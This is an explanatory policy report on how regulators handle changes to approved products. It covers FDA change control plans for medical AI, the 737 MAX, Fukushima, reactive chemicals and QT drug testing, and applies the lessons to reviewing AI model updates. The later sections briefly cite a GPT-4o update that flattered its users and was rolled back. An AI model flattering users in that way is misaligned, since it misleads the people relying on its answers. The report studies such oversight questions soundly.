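As under the nuclear rule, the outcome depends on which hazards the company's own engineers have thought of and recorded. Under the guidance, they should consider unintended consequences, such as an operating system upgrade that disrupts other software in the device.

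### The three parts of a change plan

Separate submissions work poorly for software that a company wants to retrain often. If each clearance takes 151 days and the company waits for one before starting the next, it can complete only about two a year.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, its version of a pre-authorised change plan, as part of its decision on a device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps them.

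Suppose a company sells software that helps doctors spot melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs from two models of skin camera. It wants to retrain the software as it collects more photographs.

The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company plans to make and the performance it expects from them. It might include retraining on new photographs from the same two cameras, but a promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

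The modification protocol states how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, and what marks the software must reach to pass. The FDA advises companies to keep test data separate from training data and generally to take the two from different clinical sites. Otherwise, the software could score well by recognising quirks of one hospital's photographs. The company sets the pass marks before retraining, so it cannot lower them after a disappointing result and still follow the plan.

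The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the protocol deals with the risks. For example, new photographs mostly from older patients could make the software less accurate for younger ones, so the company would test each age group separately.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its decision has to cover every modification in the plan. A plan may allow the software to update automatically.

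### A change inside the plan and one outside it

The company retrains its software and tests both versions on photographs of 200 melanomas and 800 harmless moles. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Pass mark in the plan | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (melanomas detected) | At least 90% | 180 of 200 (90%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| Specificity (harmless moles correctly cleared) | At least 80% | 656 of 800 (82%) | 664 of 800 (83%) |
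| Largest drop in sensitivity for any age group, sex or skin tone | No more than 2 points | Not applicable | 1 point |

The company can release this version without another submission, because the plan lists the change and the software passed the agreed tests. If sensitivity had fallen to 88%, the company could not have released the update under the plan. Selling it anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized.

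The company then wants patients to photograph their own moles at home with a phone. The plan covers only two skin cameras used by doctors, so this change is outside it even if the software detects 93% of melanomas in phone photographs. The company would almost certainly need a new submission, because the change affects who uses the device and for what. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

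A company has already used a plan in this way for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The developers also had to check that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. They put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

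### How many devices have plans and what the plans disclose

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers then checked what each plan disclosed:

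| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will learn of changes | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

All four elements appeared in 72% of the plans. Among the plans that explained how users would learn of changes, 70% relied on labels or instructions for use, and 33% on a notice in the software. A doctor who does not reread the instructions could therefore miss an update.

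Public summaries can omit trade secrets, so an element missing from a summary may still be in the plan the company gave the FDA. The low number of plans also does not show that the other devices are unsafe, because a manufacturer that does not intend to make significant changes has little reason to write one. But Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what discourages companies.

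The exact number of plans is uncertain. Almarie and colleagues used FDA summaries to count 28 plans (16.7%) among the devices authorised in 2024. A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, counted another 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. These total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found across all specialties over three years. Errors in the records may explain part of the difference. The preprint's researchers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and the device's own summary for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

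The preprint also scored how completely the public documents described each plan, based on eight points from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance, or a level of decline that would trigger retraining. So outsiders can often see what a company plans to change, but not how it would notice that a change had gone wrong in use.

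### Effects that the plan's authors did not foresee

A change can pass every test in a plan and still make a device worse for some patients. Suppose that in 10 of the 200 melanoma photographs, a doctor had circled the lesion in ink.

| Melanomas detected | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| With ink | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Without ink | 171 of 190 | 181 of 190 |
| Total | 180 of 200 | 186 of 200 |

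The retrained software misses half of the inked melanomas, but its overall result improves because it does better on the others. The plan requires separate results for age, sex and skin tone but not for ink, so nobody calculates that figure, and the company has still followed the plan exactly. FDA review has an advantage over a gate that only the company designs, because a reviewer might have asked about ink before authorising the plan, but the reviewer would also have had to think of it.

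Reports from users may not reveal the problem either. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A doctor may report one missed melanoma, but no single case shows that the software has become worse at detecting melanoma.

This software's hazards are fairly narrow. It can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and a large, varied test set measures both. The ink problem involves a known hazard under conditions the tests left out. A plan gives much weaker protection if an update can introduce a kind of harm that the plan's tests do not measure.

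### Small changes that add up

The FDA's rule for changes gives some protection against gradual decline. The FDA expects a manufacturer to compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, so if three updates outside the plan each lower the melanoma software's sensitivity by one point, they count as a three-point drop. The manufacturer should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. The nuclear rule protects less against gradual decline because its baseline is the current plant.

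However, each new clearance resets the baseline. Other companies can also use the cleared device as a predicate for their own products, which can then become predicates for others. The FDA may find each device substantially equivalent to the one before, even if the last differs greatly from the first.

The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup, through the 510(k) route without requiring a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predicates, their predicates, and so on, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades. Some were metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had stopped using because too many patients needed repeat operations.

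DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. Metal particles from the joint could damage the surrounding tissue. In 2016, the FDA began requiring full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

The ancestry shows that a design can reach patients through a long series of equivalence decisions before anyone has tested it in a clinical trial. The FDA's rule on cumulative changes could not prevent this, because the series spanned different products. The ancestry does not prove that accumulated changes caused the failures. The same design might have failed if DePuy had introduced it in a single step, and regulators outside the US, who did not use the 510(k) system, also allowed ASR hips onto the market.

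AI-enabled devices are forming similar chains. Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the devices cleared in 2024. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, which would allow four or five generations in a decade. More than a third of the distinct predicates did not use machine learning, so some companies compared a trained model with conventional software.

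Section 515C limits how far change plans can add to this drift. If a predicate has a plan, a new device must be equivalent to the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But if the FDA later clears the changed version in a new submission, other companies can use that version as a predicate.

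## What regulators did when a missing hazard came to light

Aviation regulators also let a manufacturer build on the approval of an earlier product, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a safety review done this way can miss a serious hazard. Nuclear, chemical and drug regulators have faced similar omissions and chosen quite different remedies.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner design needs a type certificate, the regulator's confirmation that it meets safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967. When a manufacturer changes a certified design, the changed-product rule generally requires the changed and affected parts to meet the latest standards. The other parts can stay under older standards. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the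 737.

The MAX had new engines and handled differently from its predecessor. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, but extended it to low speeds during flight testing because the aircraft handled unacceptably when it was close to a stall. The maximum distance MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated rose from 0.6 degrees to about 2.5.

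Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the certification for the Joint Authorities Technical Review. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they reported that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as it expanded MCAS, and that the certification plans did not describe the low-speed version. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, so the FAA's engineers could not easily see how it had changed.

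Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a fault. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees by then, and would have taken just over nine seconds to move it the full 2.5 degrees. The reviewers found no research to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even to events they expected.

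The estimate of how often MCAS would fail dangerously had another weakness. A failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" could have a probability of at most $10^{-7}$. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a probability of $10^{-3}$ that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, which would leave room for a failure rate of:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-4}$$

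This allowed MCAS to be a thousand times less reliable than the limit suggests. The reviewers objected to using the $10^{-3}$ figure here because they believed it was meant for choosing flight tests.

MCAS took its readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had not changed the sensor, and none of its other changes affected it, so the sensor fell outside the review of "change and areas affected by the change". The reviewers recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the scope of the review. That would have drawn attention to the sensor, because the new software depended on it.

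The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, which suggests that the rule was too narrow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) puts more blame on people, faulting Boeing's managers for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". Both explanations can be true. A broader rule would have given the FAA office that oversaw Boeing even more to check, and that office had 45 staff, while the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500.

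Two crashes that killed 346 people exposed the omission. Nine days after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis, which the House committee later released, that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

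The US grounding lasted 20 months. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required new simulator training for pilots and new software that compares two sensors, activates MCAS only once per event and leaves pilots enough control to override it.

In December 2020, Congress passed an aircraft certification law that required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and the FAA to revisit the changed-product rule. The FAA did not propose detailed disclosure rules until January 2024, in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). That April, FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the duty to run a safety management system to companies that both hold an aircraft's design approval and build it, according to AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*. A safety management system is an organised process for finding hazards and controlling their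 risks.

A third rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardises how manufacturers assess different systems, partly to catch hazards that separate requirements miss. It mainly addresses hidden failures that become dangerous when a second part fails. Much of it is older than the MAX. European regulators adopted some of the same recommendations in 2003, 21 years before the FAA did.

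The rule also responds to a 2014 recommendation by US accident investigators that the FAA ensure manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA published its guidance on this ten years later, long after Boeing had relied on its four-second assumption for the MAX. The rule applies to applicants for type certificates, so it does not by itself require manufacturers to reassess aircraft already in service. It amends the design standards but not the wording of the changed-product rule.

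### Fukushima and the plant-by-plant reassessments

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and its operator, TEPCO, later raised the figure to about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that exceeded 14 metres at the plant, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The earthquake and tsunami together knocked out most of the plant's power, including the supply operators needed to cool the reactors.

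TEPCO's staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for further study but did not strengthen the plant's defences in time. It reported the figure to Japan's regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force reported in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent risk but recommended improvements. On 12 March 2012, the NRC ordered every operating plant to be able to cool its reactors and spent fuel indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current. Operators bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. The order did not depend on predicting which disaster would cut the power.

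The NRC also told operators to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods. Power Magazine reports that plants in the central and eastern United States had a year and a half to reassess earthquake hazards, and western plants had three years. The NRC later told 33 plants to do detailed seismic risk studies because the new estimates exceeded the levels they were originally designed for. Under a revised schedule, the last studies were due in December 2019, nearly nine years after the accident.

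*NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, a statement from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that roughly two-thirds of US nuclear plants faced flood hazards greater than they were originally designed for. Those plants were not necessarily unsafe, since a plant may have spare margin or other ways to keep its fuel cool.

In 2015, NRC staff proposed a permanent rule requiring operators to protect their FLEX equipment against the reassessed hazards. In January 2019, the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop this requirement. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that they split along party lines. The final rule requires operators to protect the equipment only against events as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design.

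The majority relied on the NRC's backfit rule, which limits new requirements for already licensed plants. The NRC can impose a requirement if adequate protection of the public depends on it. Otherwise it generally has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. The majority considered that the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection. The reassessments used methods meant for new plants, with cautious assumptions, so a higher estimate did not prove that an old plant needed stronger defences. The NRC would decide on further changes plant by plant.

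Commissioner Jeff Baran disagreed in a letter to two senators, which the NRC (2019) published. He argued that operators could now rely on flood estimates made decades ago, and that emergency equipment is of little use if the flood that disables the plant also destroys the equipment. He called the decision a "complete U-turn" because the commission had repeatedly found the requirement necessary. He also wrote that no public comment had questioned the need for the requirement. The NRC's notice largely supports this claim, since it describes commenters asking for more flexibility in how operators deal with the new hazards.

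The majority had a reasonable case against a uniform standard, since the reassessments varied from plant to plant. But its approach gives weight to the original design figures, and Fukushima had shown that such figures can be badly wrong. Case-by-case decisions could protect a plant with a serious gap if the NRC acts on the results, but they give the public no general assurance that the portable equipment would survive the floods that operators now consider possible.

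### Reactive chemicals and management of change

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced its process safety management rule in 1992 to prevent disasters at chemical plants. The rule covers sites that hold more than a set amount of any of 137 listed chemicals, or large quantities of flammable liquids or gases. Employers must analyse the hazards of each covered process and repeat the analysis at least every five years.

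The rule also requires "management of change". Before changing the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures of a covered process, the employer must follow a written procedure that deals with:

1. the technical reason for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any changes needed to the operating instructions
4. how long the change will last
5. who has to authorise it

The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the old one. Employers must tell affected workers about the change and train them before the process restarts. This requirement is broader than the NRC's rule on plant changes in one way, because it applies whether or not an engineer judges that a change may affect safety. But employers review their own changes, and no regulator has to approve them.

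Its value is clearest when a change looks routine. Suppose a company moves a reaction that gives off heat into a tank of the same shape with twice the volume. The full tank produces twice as much heat, but the surface through which the company can cool it grows more slowly:

$$\frac{\text{new surface per litre}}{\text{old surface per litre}} = \frac{2^{2/3}}{2} \approx 0.79$$

The company has lost 21% of its cooling surface per litre. If heat builds up faster than the cooling system can remove it, the reaction speeds up and produces still more heat. This runaway reaction can burst the tank.

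In April 1998, a runaway reaction at Morton International's dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, found that Morton had moved the process to larger vessels and increased the batch size without a management-of-change review. OSHA's rule did not require one because the chemicals in the process were not on the rule's list.

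The CSB then looked for similar accidents. Its October 2002 study identified 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 caused a total of 108 deaths. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's process safety rule nor a similar rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered.

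A list of substances suits this hazard poorly because the danger often comes from combining chemicals, which can each be stable in storage but react violently when mixed. OSHA had chosen its reactive chemicals using instability ratings that the National Fire Protection Association designed mainly to help emergency crews. About 60% of the incidents involved chemicals that had no rating or were rated as having no special hazard.

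The study probably missed incidents, because no official database recorded them all, and the CSB could not calculate how often they occurred. In about 90% of the cases it analysed, published literature already described the hazard, so most companies could have recognised the danger without new science if they had looked for it.

The CSB recommended that OSHA extend its rule using objective criteria, such as how much heat or gas a reaction can release, and that the EPA cover reactive hazards explicitly. OSHA chose to promote guidance and training with industry groups. In 2003, New Jersey added reactive substances to its accident prevention rules, including mixtures that contain certain chemical groups, with thresholds linked to the heat they can release.

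In December 2007, an explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killed four people and injured 32 while the company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. The CSB found that T2 had not recognised the hazard of a runaway reaction, and had increased the batch size by a third at batch 42 with no recorded analysis of the effect. The next 132 batches did not explode, which may have looked like evidence that the change was safe.

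In April 2013, ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which was also missing from OSHA's process safety list, exploded at a storage site in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. OSHA asked in December 2013 whether it should cover more reactive hazards, and consulted again in 2022. By the end of 2024, more than 22 years after the CSB's recommendation, it had not amended the rule, and federal regulators had not ordered a general reassessment of existing plants for reactive hazards. They could still penalise a company for a recognised danger under the general duty to provide a safe workplace, but inspectors usually do this after an accident.

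### Heart-rhythm disturbance caused by drugs

Some medicines, including ones that aren't meant to treat the heart, can trigger torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm. For a long time, drug companies did not have to test for this systematically.

The allergy drug terfenadine reached the US market in 1985. In 1990, doctors described a 39-year-old woman who developed torsades, a heart-rhythm abnormality, after taking it with the antifungal drug ketoconazole. Ketoconazole slows the breakdown of terfenadine, so the amount in her blood rose sharply. The FDA added its strongest warning in 1992, and terfenadine left the US market in 1998. The heartburn drug cisapride left the market in 2000, after the FDA had received 341 reports of heart-rhythm abnormalities, including 80 deaths. These reports do not prove that cisapride caused every death, and many cases probably went unreported.

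Ordinary clinical trials are too small to find such a rare effect. If a drug causes torsades in one of every 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing no case in a trial of 3,000 is:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{3000} \approx 0.74$$

Regulators therefore turned to a warning sign that they could measure in far fewer people. The QT interval is the time on a heart tracing from the start of the electrical signal that makes the main chambers contract until they have recharged. Drugs that cause torsades usually lengthen it. Since the interval also shortens when the heart beats faster, researchers correct it for heart rate, often with this formula:

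$$QTc = \frac{QT}{\sqrt[3]{RR}}$$

$RR$ is the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, $RR$ is 0.8, so a QT interval of 380 milliseconds gives a corrected value of about 409 milliseconds.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, adopted guideline E14 in May 2005. The guideline called for a "thorough QT study" of most new drugs that reach the bloodstream. Volunteers, usually healthy, receive the drug at normal and much higher doses. They also receive a placebo and a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study does not detect the control's effect, it may be too insensitive to rule out a similar effect from the new drug.

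A result is negative if the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. A drug with an average effect of 6 milliseconds and an upper limit of 11 would therefore test positive, even though its average is below 10. A positive result does not ban the drug, but the company must monitor heart tracings more closely in later trials.

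E14 applied mainly to new drugs. An approved drug needed a study only in certain cases, such as when a company wanted to sell it at a much higher dose, so most older products stayed on sale without one. In 2009, the FDA required the manufacturer of propoxyphene, a painkiller used in the United States since 1957, to study the drug's effects on the heart. The study found significant changes in the heart's electrical activity even at normal doses, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2010.

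The QT test can also raise false alarms, because some drugs, such as the angina drug ranolazine, lengthen the interval but rarely cause torsades. A company might abandon a useful drug because of a positive result, and few people outside the company would know.

The ICH has since made the requirement easier to meet, though companies must still check for the hazard. In 2015, it allowed them to use the relationship between drug concentration and QT interval in early trials, which can make a separate study unnecessary. In 2022, it explained how they could combine laboratory and animal results with human data, including when a standard study is not feasible.

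The QT study still covers only one kind of harm to the heart. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. QT studies are not designed to detect that risk.

### The remedies compared

| Case | Starting point | Action on what was already in use | New general requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | Grounding, March 2019 | FAA rules, 2024 |
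| US response to Fukushima | Accident, March 2011 | Orders and reassessments, March 2012 | NRC rule, August 2019 |
| Reactive chemicals | CSB study, October 2002 | No general federal order | None from OSHA by the end of 2024 |
| Heart-rhythm disturbance | Terfenadine case, 1990 | Warnings and withdrawals, one drug at a time | ICH guideline, May 2005 |

The delays are only roughly comparable because their starting points are not equivalent. Regulators acted fastest when they could link a disaster to one product or a small group of licensed plants. Reactive hazards are spread across thousands of companies, and each accident can look like a local failure.

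These cases are evidence of how an omission can happen and of what each remedy can and cannot do. They cannot be used to estimate how often safety analyses miss something important, because well-documented failures are a selected sample. Investigators write long reports after people die or a costly plant shuts down, as at San Onofre. They rarely study a missing hazard that never caused an accident, or one that an engineer noticed in time.

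A new universal test worked well for heart rhythm because many different drugs produced the same measurable warning sign. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania are a similar remedy. They can catch the same faults in every later model, but not unrelated ones. Developers could also borrow the positive control. For example, OpenAI could run its sycophancy test on the GPT-4o snapshot it withdrew in April 2025. If that snapshot passed, the test would be too weak to clear a new model.

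A one-off reassessment covers products and plants already in use, which a test for new applicants mostly does not. But its results become outdated, and regulators still have to decide what to do with them. US plant operators spent years recalculating their flood hazards, but the final rule did not require them to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. An AI developer that reassessed all its deployed models after an incident would face the same problem if it had not decided beforehand which results would lead to action.

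Adding hazards to a list works well when each belongs to one substance or capability, but less well when the danger comes from a combination. New Jersey partly solved this by including mixtures and measuring the heat they release. The MAX also involved a combination, since its new software was dangerous mainly because it relied on one old sensor. Similarly, a developer that lists "memory" and "user ratings" as separate risks could miss the risk they create together.

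A general duty to look for hazards can cover dangers that nobody has listed. Safety management systems create such a duty for aircraft manufacturers, and the Energy Department's rule requires a contractor to act when it finds that its safety analysis may be inadequate. A general duty to look for hazards is hard to enforce, as is the open search in the EU code. The 2008 tsunami calculation shows that finding a hazard is of little use if nobody has to act on it by a fixed date.

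The NRC's order on emergency power instead reduced the damage from many causes without requiring operators to identify them all. The closest equivalent for AI is the ability to return quickly to an earlier snapshot. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o even though it had no release test for flattery, but only because users and staff noticed the fault within days. A harm that develops over months of conversation would give much less warning.

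## Whether changes that affect unevaluated hazards should be held for review

Rolling back a bad update limits its harm only after users have received it. Holding updates for review before release could prevent the harm, but it would also delay good updates. Developers and regulators have several options between publishing a note about each change and waiting for a regulator to approve it.

### Six options, from weakest to strongest

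| Option | What happens before all users get the change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | At most, the developer publishes a notice | Developer |
| Written screening question | Staff record whether the change could worsen an untested hazard | Team making the change |
| Staged release with rollback | A small group uses the new version while staff watch for harm | Developer |
| Internal review | Reviewers outside the team examine the change | Developer's reviewers |
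| Pre-authorised plan | The change passes tests that a regulator approved earlier | Regulator, once for a range of changes |
| Prior approval | A regulator examines the change | Regulator, each time |

Disclosure takes little effort, but developers can disclose only what they know. OpenAI could not have published a flattery score for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had no test for flattery.

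A screening question makes staff look for gaps in the tests. It might read: "Could this change worsen any harm that our release tests do not measure? If so, name the harm and explain how." Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a similar exercise for product uses, in which teams think through "unsupported uses", including foreseeable uses for which the company has not evaluated a system. An inspector can also challenge a written answer later.

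In a staged release, the developer gives the change to a small share of users, then widens the release if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, restoring the old weights may not be enough. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, recommends keeping the earlier model together with the settings and data definitions it worked with. It also notes that a rollback does not erase forecasts people have already used. The same is true of advice a chatbot has already given.

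Internal review brings in people who did not build the change, but Caputo (2026) warns in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that auditors inside an organisation may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they check.

A pre-authorised plan for a chatbot could allow retraining on newer data, with agreed tests for flattery and self-harm. If the plan also listed the permitted reward signals, adding an unlisted one, such as the thumbs-up signal OpenAI added in April 2025, would need separate approval.

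US proposals for stronger powers have not become law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models. *United States* (Tam), a lawyer's summary of the emerging rules, describes other bills that would require evaluations before deployment or ways to suspend dangerous systems.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out California's next steps. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state recommends that licensed independent organisations test models continuously and send their full findings to regulators. Officials could also halt a model immediately, before a court reviewed the order, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe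 or a serious risk of losing control, so they could not use this power against an update that merely made a model flatter its users.

### Which changes deserve a full review

For medical AI, *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) treats any modification, however minor, as a new version of the model and recommends repeating the original assessment. This would catch a loss of accuracy for one group of patients if the original assessment measured accuracy for that group. But the invented homework assistant would still pass, because its original tests did not cover dieting advice.

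Caputo argues that full legal process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment". His proposal concerns AI that US government agencies use to make decisions, such as whether to grant disability benefits. An agency would judge whether a change is material by four factors:

- **Outcomes:** the share of approved claims moves by more than a limit set in advance.
- **Reasoning:** the system starts to rely on medical evidence instead of work history, for example, so claimants need to submit different documents.
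- **Population:** the system becomes less accurate for a particular group.
- **Architecture:** the agency replaces the basic design of the model.

After a material change, the agency would update its documentation, notify the public and explain the expected effects. If the change altered the standard the agency applies to claims, Caputo would treat it as a rule amendment, which requires the usual legal procedure.

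These factors suit a benefits system well because it is clear which outcomes to count. A chatbot's outcomes are far more varied, and a developer would have to decide to count flattering replies before it could notice an increase in them.

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes sorting changes by type. Updates that add capabilities, features or platforms would require a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The organisation argues that businesses will adopt AI more readily if they can trust updates, and cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers.

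Sorting changes by type is quick and directs effort towards those with an obvious route to harm. However, the developer assigns the type before anyone knows the change's effects, so it may choose the wrong one. The Future Society also recommends monitoring how updates affect behaviour over time, which could correct some of these mistakes after release.

### What developers object to

Developers have objected mainly to the work that regular reporting requires. In February 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the German economy ministry a two-page paper on the second draft of the EU's code of practice, according to the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). The paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that six-monthly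 reports would divert safety engineers into producing redundant documents. Microsoft wanted to update its reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile.

Google's German subsidiary filed two papers with similar complaints that month, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned that compulsory outside risk assessments could create bottlenecks. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint statement by several unnamed AI providers, asked for "evaluations tied to material changes rather than arbitrary timelines".

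The developers were therefore asking for changes to trigger re-evaluation. They have a point about timing, since testing every six months is unnecessary if nothing has changed. But their trigger would mostly detect changes in hazards that the company already measures.

None of the three papers estimated the staff time involved, and all came from companies with a commercial interest in lighter rules. The final code kept the six-monthly reports, with some exemptions. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Microsoft then signed it, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google also committed to it. *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* reports that Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. Most of these companies therefore found the final burden acceptable, although holding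 individual updates for review could be much more burdensome.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple model can compare the harm that a review prevents with the cost of waiting for it. All the figures in this model are illustrative and do not describe a real product. The developer should hold a change for review if:

$$p \times L \times d > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the change worsens an unevaluated hazard, $L$ is the loss if it does, $d$ is the share of such cases that a review would catch, and $C$ is the cost of the delay. Suppose $L$ is $200 million, $d$ is 40% and $C$ is $1 million.

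If $p$ is 0.5%, a review prevents an expected loss of $0.4 million, which is less than the delay costs, so the developer should release the change. If $p$ is 5%, the review prevents an expected loss of $4 million and is worth the delay. The expected loss equals the cost of the delay when $p$ is 1.25%.

Small risks add up over many updates. If a developer releases fifty independent updates with a 0.5% risk each, the chance of at least one harmful change is:

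$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{50} \approx 22\%$$

Reviewing all fifty updates would cost $50 million and prevent an expected loss of only $20 million. The developer would do much better if it could tell which updates are risky. Suppose five of the fifty carry a 5% risk each and the other 45 carry none, so the average is still 0.5%.

| Policy | Cost of delay | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Review all fifty updates | $50 million | $20 million |
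| Review the five risky updates | $5 million | $20 million |
| Review five updates chosen at random | $5 million | $2 million |

A gate is therefore worth its cost here only if the screening question does better than chance at finding risky updates. The screening can make some mistakes, since if staff picked three of the risky updates and two harmless ones, they would still prevent $12 million in losses for $5 million.

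A developer might not hold a risky change voluntarily, because it pays for the delay while users suffer most of the harm. In the same model, if the company bears only a tenth of the $200 million loss, reviewing an update with a 5% risk saves it $0.4 million and costs it $1 million. It would release the update without review, although a review would prevent $4 million in losses overall. This is the main economic argument for legally requiring developers to hold such changes for review.

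Nobody has good estimates of $p$ for real updates, and The Future Society's count of potentially risky updates can't be used as one. The losses from delaying updates are also uncertain, and they include benefits that users miss. The Future Society found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

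### Hazards nobody has imagined

One objection to a gate is that reviewers cannot look for a hazard nobody has thought of. In the model, $d$ is close to zero for such a hazard, so a delay achieves almost nothing.

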